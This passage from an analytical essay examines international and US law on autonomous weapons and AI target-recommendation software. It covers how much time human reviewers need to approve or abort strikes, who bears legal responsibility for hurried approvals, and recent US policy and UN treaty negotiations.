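None of these articles mentions autonomous weapons or requires a person to be present when a weapon fires. *Out of the Loop* (Schmitt and Thurnher, 2013) argues that existing law is enough to control such weapons. Schmitt and Thurnher write that some would be unlawful in themselves, but others only if a force used them unlawfully. They also point out that a person is never entirely absent, since somebody programs the weapon and somebody decides to send it into a particular area. On this view, a commander who sets an appropriate limit before launch has exercised the judgment that the law requires.

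Schmitt and Thurnher expected the United States to take humans out of the loop because of jamming, the speed of combat and the large crews that remotely piloted aircraft need. One source puts the minimum for a Predator at 55 people. These reasons explain why forces want weapons that can strike without human approval, but they do not show that such weapons would comply with the law. In their legal case, Schmitt and Thurnher argue that the law regulates how a force uses a weapon, and they warn that a ban could prevent the use of systems that would spare civilians.

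Kevin Jon Heller, who wrote *Beyond the Ban* with Trabucco, supports a similar conclusion with psychological evidence that people under pressure misjudge what they see. If they do, there seems to be little reason for the law to require their judgment at the last second.

The legal scholar Daniele Amoroso and the philosopher Guglielmo Tamburrini defend human control on the basis of three roles. The human acts as a fail-safe who can stop a malfunctioning weapon from hitting civilians, bears accountability if the attack breaks the law, and serves as a moral agent, so that a person and not a machine decides whether others live or die. They would require a high degree of human control by default and allow less only in agreed exceptions, such as defence against incoming missiles.

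Heller's evidence counts most against the first task, because experiments with the guessing robot suggest that a tired reviewer is a poor fail-safe. It does not rule out the other two, since someone could hold that a person must decide even if a machine makes fewer mistakes. Trumbull's argument that people cannot delegate their legal duties is of this kind.

But all three tasks take time. A person with two seconds can do little to catch an error. If they approve the strike, they become answerable for something they barely influenced. And they can hardly make a moral decision about the people in the car without time to consider who those people are. Anyone who wants a human involved at the moment of attack for these reasons should also want that person to have enough time to think. Where that is impossible, Amoroso and Tamburrini's own reasons favour an earlier human decision with strict limits,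 or no attack, over a hurried approval.

The protocol places duties on those who "plan or decide upon" an attack, so its text fits a decision made in advance fairly well. It fits less well when nobody supervises the weapon for days, because the duty to cancel continues until the weapon hits. A weapon that can detect the bus and abort might satisfy that duty without a human, but lawyers disagree about whether this would be enough.

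### Who answers for a hurried approval or a missed abort

The state is responsible whether a person or a program took the last step. Under Article 91 of the protocol, a party to a conflict is responsible for everything that members of its armed forces do, and must pay compensation for violations if the case demands it. Nobody needs to identify a guilty officer first.

Individual criminal responsibility is much narrower. The International Criminal Court's statute requires an intentional attack, launched with the knowledge that it would cause clearly excessive civilian harm. A reviewer who approves a strike after five seconds without realizing that children are present does not have that knowledge. The statute also makes commanders liable for crimes by their subordinates that they should have known about, but a careless mistake is usually not a crime under the statute. The United States, Israel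 and Iran have not joined the court.

Judges do not excuse every mistake made in a hurry. In its 2003 judgment against the Bosnian Serb general Stanislav Galić, the tribunal for the former Yugoslavia asked what a reasonably well-informed person would have expected when making reasonable use of the information available. By that standard, a reviewer who did not look at a bus shown on the screen is in a worse legal position than one who was shown only an empty road.

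In practice, discipline inside the armed forces is more likely than a trial. After the attack on the hospital in Kunduz, the US military disciplined 16 people but charged none with a crime, on the grounds that the attack was unintentional. It punished nobody for the Kabul strike, which Pentagon officials blamed on failures in the process rather than individual misconduct. They may be right, but if everyone followed the process, the people who designed it should be held responsible.

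It would be unfair to blame a reviewer for missing something nobody showed them. The anthropologist Madeleine Elish uses the term "moral crumple zone" for a person who takes the blame when an automated system they had little control over fails. A reviewer with six seconds, one blurred image and a finished legal justification for the strike is in this position. Douer and Meyer gave the same warning.

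However, a reviewer short of time or information can usually still refuse. It is therefore fair to criticize a reviewer who approved the strike without knowing who was in the car, even though they could not have found out. This argument fails where refusing may also kill people, as it might on the ship. It is also weaker if superiors punish reviewers for every target that escapes, because a reviewer who will lose their job for refusing strikes does not really have a choice.

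The commander who set the staffing, the time-out and the default usually had days to think about them. If a strike goes ahead because no answer came, nobody reviewed it, and the closest thing to a decision to fire was the earlier choice to make firing the default. Responsibility for a missed abort may also lie with earlier decisions, depending on how much time the crew had. A crew that saw the bus 20 seconds before impact and kept the missile on course bears a great deal of responsibility. If the crew had only one second, investigators should ask who chose the weapon, who checked the road and when. If a program on board failed to recognize the bus, they should question whoever tested the program and whoever decided to use it on a road with traffic.

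### US policy

The 2023 Department of Defense directive requires appropriate human judgment. It also requires those who authorize, direct or operate the weapons to do so with appropriate care and in line with the law of war, safety rules and rules of engagement (Garamone, 2023, *DOD Updates Autonomy in Weapons System Directive*). The directive does not specify how long appropriate judgment takes. In a 2018 paper for the UN talks, the US government called "appropriate" a flexible term and rejected a single level of human judgment for every weapon and situation.

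In June 2026 President Trump ordered the Pentagon to revise the directive within 90 days, by 3 September, and to review it every year (White House, *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11*, 2026). It is unclear whether the Pentagon met the deadline, so the 2023 version remains the best guide to the details.

The memorandum's main aim is to speed up the military's adoption of AI. It requires AI systems to be controllable, which it defines as the ability to monitor a system and "take corrective action as needed". An abort command would be one such action, but the memorandum does not require that anyone have enough time to use it. It also holds commanders accountable "at every level of command", but that passage concerns Americans' privacy and civil liberties, not strikes on foreign roads.

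The revised targeting doctrine of April 2026 puts more emphasis on speed. According to the Bloomberg report in NDTV, it predicts that AI will shorten the time between detecting a target and firing, and that the pace of war may require "completely autonomous systems". It calls for unambiguous ethical guidelines on decisions made with AI but does not supply them. The Pentagon has not published the doctrine, so outsiders cannot check whether it sets any time for review.

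The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) describes a draft defence bill that the Senate Armed Services Committee finished in June. The bill would write the requirement for appropriate human judgment into law. Operators would have to be able to supervise a weapon, intervene and stop it. The military would have to record the data and logic behind each choice of target, and log failures and near misses.

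Those records would help investigators decide who should be held responsible for a hurried approval. A near miss with a bus would be recorded even though nobody died. But a weapon that gave its operator a stop button and one second to press it could arguably still meet the draft's requirement. The draft also urges the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of these technologies. The Pentagon's testing office would have to check that the weapons work against enemies who adapt, but the department's budget request would cut that office's funding by two-thirds.

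All these texts cover weapons more clearly than the software that recommends targets. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* argues that software that combines sensor data, selects targets and decides when to strike should count as part of an autonomous weapon system. If the Pentagon adopted that definition, a system like Maven would be harder to treat as only a planning aid, and the directive's requirements might apply to the reviewers who approve its target lists.

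The companies that supply the software have little power to require a pause themselves. Anthropic wanted its contract to rule out using its technology in fully autonomous weapons. Defense Secretary Hegseth insisted on allowing any use the Pentagon considered lawful, according to the Associated Press report in Broadband Breakfast's *Trump Calls for Military to Accelerate Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2026). A contract whose only limit is lawfulness sets no review time, because the law sets none.

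### The ICRC and the UN talks

The ICRC wants a binding treaty that would prohibit autonomous weapons whose effects people cannot predict and those that target human beings directly, and would restrict the rest. Under such a treaty, a force could not send an autonomous weapon to hunt the enemy commander, but a crew could still attack his car with a drone it controlled. An autonomous weapon that attacks military vehicles beside a road could be lawful within limits. The ICRC's 2021 position suggests limits on the area, duration and scale of use, and on use where civilians are present. It also asks for human supervision that allows "timely intervention and deactivation". This comes close to requiring time for review, because supervision too late to save the bus would not be timely, but the position does not specify how much time.

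States discussed autonomous weapons for more than ten years under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty that restricts particular kinds of weapon. In November 2026 its 128 member states agreed to spend two years drafting an international instrument, but left open whether it will be binding. News' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026) reports that a group of government experts will write the text and recommend its legal form. The UN secretary-general had wanted a binding treaty by the end of 2026.

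Nearly 100 countries pushed for binding rules, but the United States, Russia and Israel opposed them, according to The News International's *UN talks fail to ban AI 'Killer Robots'* (2026). The members decide by consensus, so any one of them can block a proposal. The ICRC regretted the outcome and noted that 163 states had called for negotiations in a UN General Assembly committee resolution a month earlier. The Assembly does not need consensus, so these states could start a treaty there, but it might not include the countries that build the most advanced weapons.

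The protocol, the published US texts and the ICRC's position set no minimum review time, and the states at the UN have not yet written any rules that could contain one. A fixed minimum would be simple to check against message logs, and it would have exposed the 20-second approvals that Abraham's source described in Gaza. But on its own it could do harm, because a crew that fires as soon as the minimum has passed may hit a bus that an immediate strike would have missed. A minimum would protect civilians more reliably if the law also required another look at the road just before release.
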